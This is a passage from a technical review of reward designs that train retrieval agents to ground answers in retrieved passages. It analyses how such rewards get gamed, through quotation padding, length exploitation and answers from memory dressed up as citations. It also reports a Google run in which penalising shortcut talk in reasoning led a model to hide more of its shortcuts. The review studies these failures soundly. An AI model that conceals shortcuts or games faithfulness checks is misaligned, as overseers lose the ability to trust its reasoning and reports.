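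Accuracy could also fall without any gaming. An agent that sticks to its passages can't answer when a search fails to find the answer, while one that guesses from memory will sometimes be right. More faithful reasoning could therefore lead to slightly fewer right answers. The results on individual datasets don't clearly support either explanation. Dropping the delay raised the evidence link most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 0.354 to 0.595, and accuracy there rose slightly. Accuracy fell on MuSiQue, from 20.6% to 17.4%, and on Bamboogle, from 45.6% to 40.0%. Overall, the agent trained without the delay was still about as accurate as Search-R1.

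A judge that played no part in training could help to distinguish these explanations, but the small judge that supplied the reward also scored the results. Xu and colleagues argue that they limited this circularity by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the original agents and the older Claude 3.7 to label the small judge's training data. That makes the original agents' scores independent of the reward, but not the scores of the agents trained with VERITAS.

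The small judge also learned only from Search-R1's traces, and training changes how an agent writes. On Natural Questions, the small judge agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88% of Search-R1's thoughts but only 73% of those from the version with a format reward. It passed 34% of that version's thoughts, while Claude passed 24%. The two judges agreed on 87% to 97% of DeSA's thoughts, most of which failed, so unfamiliar writing does not always cause disagreement. Still, a fixed judge could become too lenient as the agent's writing moves away from the traces the judge learned from.

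*OASES* (2026) addresses this problem by training the judge alongside the agent, which should keep the judge accurate for longer. The judge scores how well the information gathered so far supports answering the question. This score measures whether the search was useful, but an agent can gather useful evidence and still answer from memory.

Even a perfect judge of the evidence link could not show that an agent relied on the evidence, because all three links can hold for an agent that already remembered the date. Guo and colleagues distinguish agents that use retrieval mainly to confirm a guess from agents that change what they do next based on the evidence, but VERITAS can give both full credit.

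### A broader score for reasoning

*From Sufficiency to Reflection* (He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan, 2025) introduces TIRESRAG-R1, which rewards several aspects of reasoning at once. The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent with outcome rewards and examined 500 of its answers on each of two datasets. A judge model, given the reference answer, decided whether the agent's trace contained enough information to reach that answer.

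The agent rarely answered correctly without enough information, doing so in 16 of 261 right answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and none of 93 on MuSiQue. But it often answered incorrectly despite having enough information, which accounted for 114 of 239 wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 127 of 407 on MuSiQue. In one case, the agent found that one film director was born in 1936 and another in 1923, then concluded that the first was born earlier. Checking that the agent quoted its evidence accurately would not catch this error.

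These counts depend on the judge, which seems to have overestimated how often the agent had enough information. When He and colleagues read the wrong answers that the judge had marked as having enough, they classified 52% as lacking some information. In those cases, the agent had either mistaken an irrelevant page for a relevant one or stopped too early.

TIRESRAG-R1's main reward is the overlap between the answer and the reference. It adds three others:

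- A sufficiency reward of 1 if a judge finds that the trace contains enough information for the reference answer.
- A thinking reward from 0 to 1, for which a judge considers the reasoning's logic, its agreement with the retrieved text, its awareness of errors and its conciseness.
- A reflection reward of 1 if the agent replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and −1 if it does the reverse.

In TIRESRAG-R1, an untuned Qwen3-8B model assigns the sufficiency and thinking scores. These rewards, too, could draw the agent away from answering correctly. VERITAS delays its reasoning rewards at the start of training. TIRESRAG-R1 instead keeps the weight of its own near the full value for most of training, then lowers it to half by the 90% mark and further after that.

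He and colleagues also penalize rollouts whose reasoning and answers don't match. They score each rollout's sufficiency, thinking and answer relative to the group's average, multiply the three scores, and apply the penalty if the product is negative. This penalizes an agent that reasons well from sufficient evidence but answers wrongly. However, if the answer is better than average while the evidence and reasoning are both worse, the product is positive and there is no penalty. An agent that gives a right answer from memory after a poor search would escape the penalty this way.

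Across four datasets, TIRESRAG-R1 answered about 39% of questions correctly, compared with 35% for a Search-R1 agent of the same size. It could also revise its answer and gave more weight to hard questions in training, so the gain cannot be attributed to the thinking reward alone. Its evaluation measured only answers, so VERITAS provides better evidence about reasoning, even though VERITAS's scoring is circular.

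The two methods reward good reasoning even when the answer is wrong. So does *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026), which rewards an agent according to how reliably its information supports an intermediate conclusion and how much the retrieved evidence adds to that reliability. An earlier method, HiPRAG, rewards good steps only if the answer is right. If the search returns only the travel page, an agent that faithfully reports 1923 gets some credit from an additive reward but none from one that requires a right answer. The additive reward therefore still encourages the agent to follow the evidence, but it also rewards some false conclusions.

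The medical system *MedAgent-R1* (2026) makes faithfulness a condition for reward, to stop agents from retrieving evidence and then guessing. This is a stronger incentive than VERITAS's 0.05, so any mistake by the judge would matter more.

### The objection to training on written reasoning

Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch misbehaviour, and training on that reasoning may teach the model to hide the misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on the final output and never on the reasoning they use to check it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that rewards based on reasoning could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when the training pressure was low. According to Mowshowitz's account of that research, models learned to conceal their intentions when the pressure was high enough.

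In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here is a way to earn reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The penalty was applied this way in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

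During this run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely reason the model mentioned shortcuts less.

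VERITAS rewards a desirable kind of writing, but it also partly works as a penalty on undesirable writing, because its judge marks down claims that the retrieved text does not support. Suppose an agent retrieves the engineering record and writes "I remember that the bridge opened in 1932". A strict judge would fail this thought for ignoring the record. The agent can earn the extra 0.05 by writing "The record gives 1932" instead, while still taking the date from memory. The reward would then have removed the only sign to a reader that the date came from memory.

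How likely this is depends on the question. In Google's run, shortcuts presumably still earned reward, so the model had a reason to keep taking them. An agent that already knows the answer has the same reason to rely on memory. If it doesn't know the answer, it has no memory to conceal, and discussing the passages may help it find the answer. VERITAS's small weights also keep the pressure low, although the run without a delay shows that even a small reward can change how an agent reasons.

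Google's finding shows why a higher evidence-link score is weak evidence that VERITAS's agents stopped answering from memory, though it does not show that VERITAS taught them to hide such answers. The replacement test, in which someone changes the date in the passages, would be more informative. If VERITAS increases reliance on the passages, its agents should change their answers more often than Search-R1 does. Xu and colleagues report only accuracy and the three links.

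Developers could avoid some of the risk by scoring a separate explanation written for the user instead of the working notes. The notes would stay useful for checking the model. But the reward would no longer apply to the steps where the agent decides what to do with its evidence, and scoring the reasoning was meant to reward those steps.

### Rewarding an accurate account of influence

Another option is to reward a model for reporting what influenced it, whether or not the influence was good. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this on multiple-choice and similar questions, without retrieval. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, with "to be helpful" and "to take credit" as options. The method has four steps:

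1. Record the model's decision on the original question.
2. Insert a word, such as "secretly" before "stayed late", and record the new decision.
3. Give the model the altered question and its new decision, and have it explain that decision.
4. Reward the explanation with 1 if it mentions the inserted word and the word changed the decision, or if it does neither. Otherwise the reward is 0.

No judge has to decide whether the explanation sounds well grounded. The researchers used equal numbers of insertions that did and did not change the decision, so a model that always or never mentions the inserted word averages only 0.5.

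They measured success by the correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. With inserted words, reinforcement learning raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. With hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they report 0.664 and 0.607. The same two figures appear for a separate experiment, in which models learned to predict whether a hint would change their decision, so one pair may be a copying error.

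In that separate experiment, fine-tuning taught the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They still failed to mention the insertions that had changed their decisions when they explained them, so being able to detect an influence is evidently not enough to make a model disclose it.

The training carried over to other datasets but only weakly to other kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints, but training it on hints did not help with inserted words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model did not report an influence. Cheah and colleagues found no increase in copying from the prompt, but they warn that shorter explanations may leave out context that people need.

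Cheah and colleagues also computed the influence labels only once, from the original model. Training can change a model's decisions, so an insertion that changed the decision at the start may no longer do so at the end. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from more accurate disclosure.

For retrieval, a similar method could reward a model for citing a passage only if removing that passage changes the answer. A model that remembers the date 1932 would get a higher reward by leaving out the citation or saying it already knew the date. This would make its explanations more honest without making it rely more on the passages, because the reward applies to an explanation written after the model has chosen its answer. The reward would also teach the model to cite neither of two passages that state the same fact, since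 removing either one leaves the answer unchanged.

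## Rewarding measured dependence on the evidence

Developers can directly reward a model for basing its answer on the passages, whereas a reward for disclosing an influence leaves the answer itself unchanged. They delete a supporting passage, measure how much less likely the response becomes, and use the difference as the reward, so no judge has to interpret the model's reasoning. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *CTRL-RAG*.

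### The CTRL-RAG reward

The method turns the leave-one-out test into a training signal. Let $D$ be the retrieved passages, $D^+$ the ones labelled as supporting, and $y$ a response of $T$ tokens. The response's log-probability, $S(y|D)$, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Tan and colleagues compute it with all the passages, then again without each supporting passage in turn. The critical passage is the one whose removal lowers the log-probability most, and the size of that drop is the response's *evidential contribution*:

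$$E(y) = S(y|D) - \min_{d \in D^+} S(y|D \text{ without } d)$$

The reward is $E(y)/\sqrt{T}$ if $E(y)$ exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a 16-token response about the bridge has a log-probability of −6 with all the passages and −14 without the engineering record. Its evidential contribution is 8, so the record made the response about 3,000 times more likely. The reward is 8/√16, or 2.

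Tan and colleagues set the threshold at 1 after finding that more than 95% of responses scoring below 1 contained no recognizable information from the supporting passages.

Dividing by the square root of the length is a compromise. If a response's length and contribution both double, with the contribution going from 8 to 16, the reward rises from 2 to 2.83. Without division, the reward would double, and a model trained this way learned to write repetitive text until it hit the length limit. Dividing by the full length would leave the reward unchanged, and a model trained this way learned little and kept its responses the same length. With the square root, responses grew for a while and then levelled off.

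Repeated references to a passage earn less than the first one. A likely reason is that both calculations include the words the model has already written. Once the response contains "1932", the model can predict a second "1932" without the record. Tan and colleagues instead credit the square root, but it divides every token's score in a response by the same number, so it can't lower repeated references relative to the first.

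### Combining dependence with correctness

Tan and colleagues warn that their reward can produce "faithfully wrong" responses, which accurately repeat a mistaken document. The labels give some protection against this, which a reward for dependence on any passage lacks. If only the engineering record counts as supporting, an answer of 1923 taken from the travel page should earn nothing, because removing the record makes 1923 more likely.

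Suppose a reward of that kind scores grounding and a second reward scores correctness, each as 0 or 1. The table shows the GRPO advantages for four rollouts when a developer adds the two scores and when a developer multiplies them.

| Rollout | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1932, read in passage 1 | 2 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1932, from memory | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
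| 1923, read in passage 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1923, a guess | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

Adding the scores for correctness and grounding gives a right answer from memory the same reward as a false one from the travel page. Multiplying them gives the clearest incentive to be both right and grounded, but it gives a right answer from memory no more reward than a wild guess. If no rollout is both right and grounded, every product is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

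The best order depends on how far the developer trusts the documents. The model that reports 1923 will be right as soon as someone corrects the travel page, while the model that answers 1932 from memory may keep giving that date after the archive changes its record. For a company's own files, a developer might therefore accept the tie, or even prefer the false answer taken from the document. On the open web, where nobody vouches for the pages, a right answer from memory should get a higher reward than a false answer from a page. A developer can do this by giving grounding half the weight of correctness. The four rewards are then 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

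*Evidence-RL* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, reaches a similar order by softening the product. It blanks out the part of the image that should contain the evidence and compares the effect with that of blanking out other parts of the same size. The result is a margin $m$ between −1 and 1, and the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m$$

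A right answer receives a reward of about 1.1 if it depends strongly on the evidence and 0.5 if it depends on the evidence no more than on the rest of the image. A wrong answer receives at most 0.1. The comparison with other regions would also be useful for text, because deleting any passage can change a response slightly.

*Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) also multiplies two terms, but it has no reference answers. It multiplies a reward for agreeing with the other rollouts by a measure of how much the reasoning depends on the image. A minority answer can then outrank the majority answer if its reasoning depends more on the image.

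Tan and colleagues chose the product. Before multiplying, they rescale the dependence rewards in each group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The least dependent response in a group therefore gets a reward of 0, even if it is right and relies heavily on its passage.

### Results for CTRL-RAG

Tan and colleagues first fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 74,109 examples from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, mostly questions that the model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. They then used about 10,000 remaining questions for reinforcement learning, 90% of which the model got right only some of the time.

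They compared five rewards:

- *Answer*: whether the response contains the reference answer.
- *Citation*: the share of supporting passages it cites.
- *Answer + citation*: the two with equal weight.
- *Dependence*: the CTRL-RAG reward alone.
- *Dependence × answer*: the product.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The PRGB benchmark measures faithfulness by putting placeholders into the passages, so that memorized facts don't help.

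| Model | Reward | Average | PRGB | PubMed | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | TriviaQA | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, reasons first | Fine-tuning only | 81.6 | 84.7 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 66.8 | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| | Answer | 83.6 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 81.5 | 70.5 | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| | Citation | 82.4 | 85.8 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 68.1 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| | Answer + citation | 83.9 | 86.6 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 81.3 | 70.7 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
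| | Dependence | 83.8 | 88.1 | 78.6 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 69.3 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| | Dependence × answer | 85.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| 8B, answers directly | Fine-tuning only | 72.0 | 74.1 | 43.0 | 74.6 | 76.1 | 60.2 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| | Answer | 77.0 | 76.6 | 58.2 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 64.3 | 91.1 | 89.7 |
| | Citation | 77.2 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 62.9 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| | Answer + citation | 79.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 78.6 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 90.4 |
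| | Dependence | 79.7 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 91.6 | 89.6 |
| | Dependence × answer | 80.4 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 65.2 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| 30B, reasons first | Fine-tuning only | 80.3 | 84.5 | 68.2 | 81.1 | 79.3 | 64.9 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| | Answer | 83.1 | 85.9 | 70.4 | 85.4 | 82.3 | 70.6 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| | Citation | 82.4 | 85.2 | 70.4 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 69.5 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| | Answer + citation | 84.2 | 86.4 | 71.8 | 86.5 | 82.5 | 73.2 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
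| | Dependence | 85.0 | 89.5 | 74.6 | 86.9 | 82.5 | 72.7 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| | Dependence × answer | 84.9 | 88.9 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 83.2 | 73.9 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| 30B, answers directly | Fine-tuning only | 77.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| | Answer | 80.0 | 76.7 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 66.2 | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| | Citation | 78.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 91.8 | 93.0 |
| | Answer + citation | 81.2 | 78.3 | 71.6 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 69.1 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
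| | Dependence | 82.3 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 69.0 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| | Dependence × answer | 83.1 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 70.5 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Tan and colleagues report that the dependence reward improved PRGB scores by more than 3 points in every comparison. That is roughly true against fine-tuning alone, where the gains were 3.4, 2.5, 5.0 and 4.9 points. But the answer reward also improved PRGB scores, and the dependence reward's advantage over it was only 1.4, 0.0, 3.6 and 2.0 points. The product did better, beating the answer reward by 1.0 to 3.0 points and the answer and citation rewards together by 1.0 to 2.8. So measuring dependence seems to help, but by less than the reported gains of more than 3 points suggest.

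For the 8B model that answers directly, the dependence reward beat the answer reward by 2.7 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from the biomedical questions in PubMed.

Tan and colleagues also measured reliance as accuracy with documents minus accuracy without them. Their final model scored 83.8% with documents and 27.9% without, a difference of 55.9 points, compared with 42.9 for Qwen's instruction-tuned 30B model. The difference grew by 6% during training, but accuracy without documents stayed about the same, so the growth reflects higher accuracy with documents and adds nothing to the accuracy figures. PRGB is better evidence, though it only tests whether a model can use its passages when it can't answer from memory. A replacement test would show whether these models still use the passages when they can answer from memory, but nobody has published one for them.

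The ablations used the 30B model that answers directly. The first column averages the individual scores that Tan and colleagues list for the six datasets other than PRGB.

| Version of the reward | Six datasets | PRGB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.2 | 73.8 |
| Critical passage, no threshold | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| Average over supporting passages, no threshold | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Critical passage, threshold | 82.9 | 78.6 |
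| Average, threshold | 82.8 | 78.6 |
| Critical passage, threshold, plus answer | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Critical passage, threshold, times answer | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| Average, threshold, plus answer | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| Average, threshold, times answer | 83.1 | 78.2 |

Most of these choices make little difference. Averaging over the supporting passages works about as well as using the critical passage, although Tan and colleagues argue that the critical passage helps the model identify essential documents. The product is not clearly better than the sum either. With the critical passage, the product scores 0.4 points higher than the sum on the six datasets and 0.7 lower on PRGB, and with averaging it scores lower on both.

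### An unstable reproduction

*LODESTAR* (2026), which proposes a different method for choosing answers, includes an independent reproduction of CTRL-RAG. Fine-tuning alone gave a score of 0.5860. Over 300 steps, reinforcement learning added at most 0.0060 and then lost the whole gain, while the reward kept rising. The reward averaged 0.158 over the steps in which no response reached the length limit and 0.347 over those in which every response did.

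The square root makes this plausible, because a longer response can still earn more if its contribution grows with its length. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the output is in a usable format. Tan and colleagues had removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, since every run with the penalty collapsed within 20 steps. Without it, the model is freer to produce strange text that earns a high reward. The reproduction served as a comparison for another method, so its settings may not have been the best for CTRL-RAG. Even so, a reward is a poor measure of progress if it can double while the answers get much worse.

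### What the measured drop can miss

CTRL-RAG needs labels for the supporting passages during training. HotpotQA and MuSiQue include these labels, but most document collections don't. If a supporting passage is unlabeled, CTRL-RAG never removes it from the input.

Redundant passages cause trouble even with perfect labels. If the engineering record and the old newspaper both give 1932, a short answer that the model read in them can fall below the threshold, because removing one passage leaves the date in the other. Tan and colleagues' introduction describes comparing all the documents with only the irrelevant ones, which would remove both copies of the date, but their formula removes one passage at a time.

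Well-known facts are harder. If the model has memorized the date, "1932" might have a probability of 0.95 with the record and 0.90 without it. The contribution is 0.05, far below the threshold, whether the model read the record or ignored it. An outcome reward also fails to favour reading the record for these questions.

A model can still get the reward on such a question by quoting the record. Suppose it remembers the date and writes a four-token answer with a log-probability of −1 with the record and −1.5 without it. The reward is 0. If it adds a 12-token quotation from the record, the total log-probability might become −4 with the record and −20 without it. The reward is then 16/√16, or 4, which is twice that of the earlier example. The date still came from memory, but the formula measures whether the wording depends on the passage, and copied wording depends on it heavily.

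Tan and colleagues found that, as training went on, the responses became steadily less likely without the critical passage. They interpret this as a move away from memory, but more quotation and more references such as "Doc 2" would produce the same trend.

### Rewards that need no passage labels

Guo and colleagues avoid labels by computing the probability of the thought and query that the agent wrote after its latest search twice, once normally and once with the model's attention to the search results blocked. The reward is the difference in log-probability per token. If a 20-token thought has a log-probability of −10 with the results visible and −30 with them blocked, the reward is 1. The extra calculation lengthened each training step by 5% to 9%.

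Without labels, the reward cannot distinguish the engineering record from the travel page. The table shows results for this reward alone and combined with an outcome reward. GPT-5.5 judged which evidence the agents used, and the answer score measures overlap with the reference answer.

| Model and reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Answer score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
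| 3B, outcome | 18.6% | 12.4% | 33.6 |
| 3B, dependence | 43.8% | 31.7% | 39.3 |
| 3B, both | 55.2% | 10.6% | 45.6 |
| 7B, outcome | 21.9% | 11.3% | 37.2 |
| 7B, dependence | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
| 7B, both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

The dependence reward alone made agents respond to whatever they retrieved, relevant or not, and increased irrelevant evidence. Adding the outcome reward more than reversed that increase. This is encouraging for the way Guo and colleagues combine the two rewards, which is to standardize them separately and add them up over the agent's turns.

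They also tried hiding only part of the context, keeping the outcome reward each time. When they hid only the supporting evidence, which requires labels, the 3B agent's answer score was 44.8, slightly below the 45.6 it reached without labels. When they hid only the irrelevant evidence, the agent's use of that evidence rose to 45.3% and its answer score fell to 34.5. So the outcome reward can largely replace labels, but it cannot make up for a dependence reward that encourages the agent to use irrelevant evidence.

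The gain in answer scores is probably smaller than it appears in the table. In a separate comparison, the same 7B model scored 42.9 with standard GRPO, well above the 37.2 listed for outcome rewards and almost equal to the score for rewarding dependence alone. Against that stronger baseline, using both rewards adds 7.5 points instead of 13.2.

Other methods score the reference answer instead of the agent's own words. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rewards a search query according to how much more likely the reference answer is given the retrieved documents than given random ones. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) similarly rewards a model for keeping evidence that helps a second, frozen model predict the answer. These rewards favour finding useful evidence, but an agent could then ignore it.

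Liang and colleagues also had trouble with well-known facts. When the model already knew the answer, good documents scored near zero, and sometimes slightly below zero because the documents introduced competing facts. They therefore set small scores to zero. They also shrank negative scores to a tenth of their size, because full-strength penalties trained the model to stop searching.

In CTRL-RAG, the model being trained also computes its own reward, so training can raise the reward by changing the scorer. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) avoids this by using a frozen copy of the base model to score how much the context helps predict the response. But the score reflects what the base model would need from the passages, which may differ from what the trained model needs.

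### Choosing citations by deletion

The rewards above try to change the response. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, keep each statement as the model wrote it and change only the citation. A good citation should be *necessary*, so that deleting the cited text makes the statement less likely, and *sufficient*, so that the statement stays likely when the cited text is all that remains. For a statement $r$, the full context $C$ and the cited text $E$, they add the two scores:

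$$[\log p(r|C) - \log p(r|C \text{ without } E)] + [\log p(r|E) - \log p(r|C)]$$

The full-context terms cancel, leaving $\log p(r|E) - \log p(r|C \text{ without } E)$. The next table uses invented values for the statement that the bridge opened in 1932, in a case where the engineering record and the newspaper both give the date and the model has not memorized it.

| Cited text | Log-probability without it | Log-probability with it alone | Reward |
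| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering record | −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Both the record and the newspaper | −4.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Passage 2, which has no date | −1.0 | −4.0 | −3.0 |

SelfCite deletes all the cited text at once, so it handles redundant sources better than CTRL-RAG does, as long as the model cites every copy. If the model has memorized the date, all the log-probabilities are close to zero, and good and bad citations receive nearly the same reward.

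Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that others had trained to cite sentences in long documents. For each statement, the model proposed ten citations and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. This raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 on a benchmark of long documents. They then trained the model to prefer the selected citations, using 2,000 questions and a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The trained model scored 77.9 with a single citation per statement, and 79.1 when the reward was again used to choose among ten. The correctness of its answers barely changed, at 69.8 compared with 69.6.

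The selected citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to prefer length instead. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched. On HotpotQA, training with this correction raised citation F1 from 64.1 to 71.5. Training without it lowered the score to 60.5 and increased the average citation length from 84 to 153 tokens. Even with the correction, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 reduced the score to 64.4 and lengthened citations to 195 tokens.

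GPT-4o scored the citations by checking whether the cited text supported each statement, whereas the reward measures how much the model relied on that text. The improvement shows that reliance and support often agree, but not how often a citation points to the text the model used. Both responses in a training pair also contain the same statements, so this training does little to encourage the model to take its facts from the documents.

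### A penalty for citations that follow planted words

Khan and Bhuyan propose turning their planting test into a training penalty, so that the model loses reward whenever its citation follows the planted phrase. They have not tried this, but the check needs no judge model or labels for supporting passages.

The penalty would apply often enough to matter. Suppose each group has eight rollouts with one claim each, and each citation moves independently of the others. About 70% of groups would include at least one penalized rollout at the base model's 14% rate on Natural Questions, and about 21% would at its 2.9% rate on RAGTruth.

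Suppose the model cites the engineering record for 1932 in the first run and the altered passage in the second. The training should penalize the second response, because lowering the probability of the first would discourage a correct citation. Even that penalty can be wrong, since the planted words sometimes make the altered passage support the claim.

A model could also avoid the penalty without improving its citations. Khan and Bhuyan always plant the phrase at the end of a passage, so the model might learn to ignore the last few words of every passage, which sometimes contain real evidence. Varying the phrase's position, which they suggest as a next experiment, would help. But a model that cites passage 1 for everything would still avoid the penalty, because its citations would never move. The penalty would therefore need to be paired with a check that the cited passage supports the claim.

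## Training a model to discount wrong documents and to abstain

A model that copies the wrong answer, 1923, from the travel page can get perfect scores for both support and reliance. Training can penalize that answer only if developers also supply information about which passages are right. They usually have this information, because they hold a reference answer and know which passages contain it, or because they wrote the false passages themselves. The model gets no such labels when a user asks a question, so the training helps only if it teaches the model to use cues that are still available then.

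### Training among distractors

In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) described an early form of this training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on questions that each came with a supporting document and four distractors. Each target response contained a quotation from the supporting document, reasoning based on that quotation, and then the answer. This model scored 35.3 on HotpotQA, while a model fine-tuned on questions and answers alone scored 4.4 when given documents at test time.

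RAFT also leaves the supporting document out of some training examples and still trains the model to give the right answer, which Zhang and colleagues say compels it to memorize. As they define the method, the target response is the same with or without the document. A model given only passages 2 and 3 would therefore learn to write 1932 and quote an engineering record that isn't in its input. This is close to training the model to post-rationalize. It makes some sense for RAFT, which they designed for a fixed collection that the model sees in both training and use, but it teaches the model to answer when the documents it is given don't support an answer, rather than to abstain.

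RAG-RL replaces the target responses with rewards (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2026, *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*). The model earns 5 points for a right answer and up to 5 more for the share of supporting passages it cites, and it loses 2 for each wrong citation. An answer of 1932 earns 10 points if it cites only passage 1 and 6 if it cites all three passages. An answer of 1923 that cites only the travel page scores −2. A badly formatted response gets no credit for its answer or citations.

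The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 5,000 questions per dataset and varied the number of distractors. The table gives results for MuSiQue, where the test input contained every supporting passage and up to 18 distractors. Both scores are F1 from 0 to 100.

| Training questions | Answer score | Citation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 25.9 | 25.4 |
| Always the maximum number of distractors | 40.9 | 53.1 |
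| Number rises steadily | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| Same questions, shuffled | 44.3 | 60.4 |
| Half with very few, then half with the maximum | 47.2 | 64.5 |
| Half and half, reward for format only | 41.3 | 42.2 |

Including easier questions helped, but Huang and colleagues found almost no difference when they shuffled the questions in one version instead of putting the easier ones first. They suggest that early in training, easy questions teach the model to cite, and harder ones then refine the skill. But the model trained on shuffled questions cited just as well, which fits this explanation poorly. Easy questions may give a clearer signal whenever they appear. The half-and-half version was also not the best on every dataset. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its citation score was 76.4, compared with 83.2 for the version in which difficulty rises steadily.

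The format reward alone produced 15 of the 21 points that the half-and-half version gained in answers, so much of that improvement had little to do with distractors. But it produced only 17 of the 39 points gained in citations, so the rewards for answers and citations mostly taught the model to pick out the relevant passages. RAG-RL's distractors are passages that don't help with the question, so the model did not practice rejecting a false date.

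Some distractors look relevant because they describe something with a similar name. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering through Backtracking Correction*, train a model to judge five passages in turn before it answers. An early misjudgement can cause later ones, so they start training from the end of the sequence. They give the model correct judgements of the earlier passages, collect the mistakes it makes after that point, and have it rewrite them while it can see the relevance labels. They then train the model to prefer the rewritten version, much as in DPO. They repeat this process, starting one passage earlier each time.

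With the same data and Llama-2-7B model, this method scored 2 to 4 points higher on four datasets than fine-tuning on complete chains of judgements. In one example, the question was who wrote *Fruits*, and the search returned pages about the manga *Fruits Basket*, a book called *The Fruits of America* and a children's book called *Fruits*. The model fine-tuned on complete chains judged all three relevant and named the manga artist. The model trained by backtracking rejected the first two and named the children's author, Valerie Bloom. This is a small success at judging whether sources are correct, since a page can be accurate and still be irrelevant to the question.

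But Mistral-7B, without this training, beat the Llama-2 version on three of the four datasets when given retrieved documents. A better base model can evidently matter more than special training. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (2025) found more broadly that the gains from complex robustness training shrank sharply as models became more powerful.

### Rewarding a model for declining

RAG-RL's inputs always include the supporting passages, so the model never meets a question that it should decline. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, build such questions from existing ones:

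1. Several retrievers each fetch five passages for every question. One matches words, another compares meanings and another picks passages at random.
2. For half of the questions, a program makes sure that the supporting passages are present, replacing the lowest-ranked ones if necessary.
3. For the other half, it removes the supporting passages and fills the gaps with distractors.

Each retriever has its own random split, so the same question can appear both with and without its evidence. The model has to check the passages to tell whether the evidence is there.

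The model must then either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient. In the second case, it may still offer an answer from memory. The rewards for the bridge would be:

| Engineering record in the input? | Response | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Quotes the record, answers 1932 | 1.5, plus credit for the quotation and the answer |
| Yes | Declares the evidence insufficient | 0.5 |
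| No | Declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
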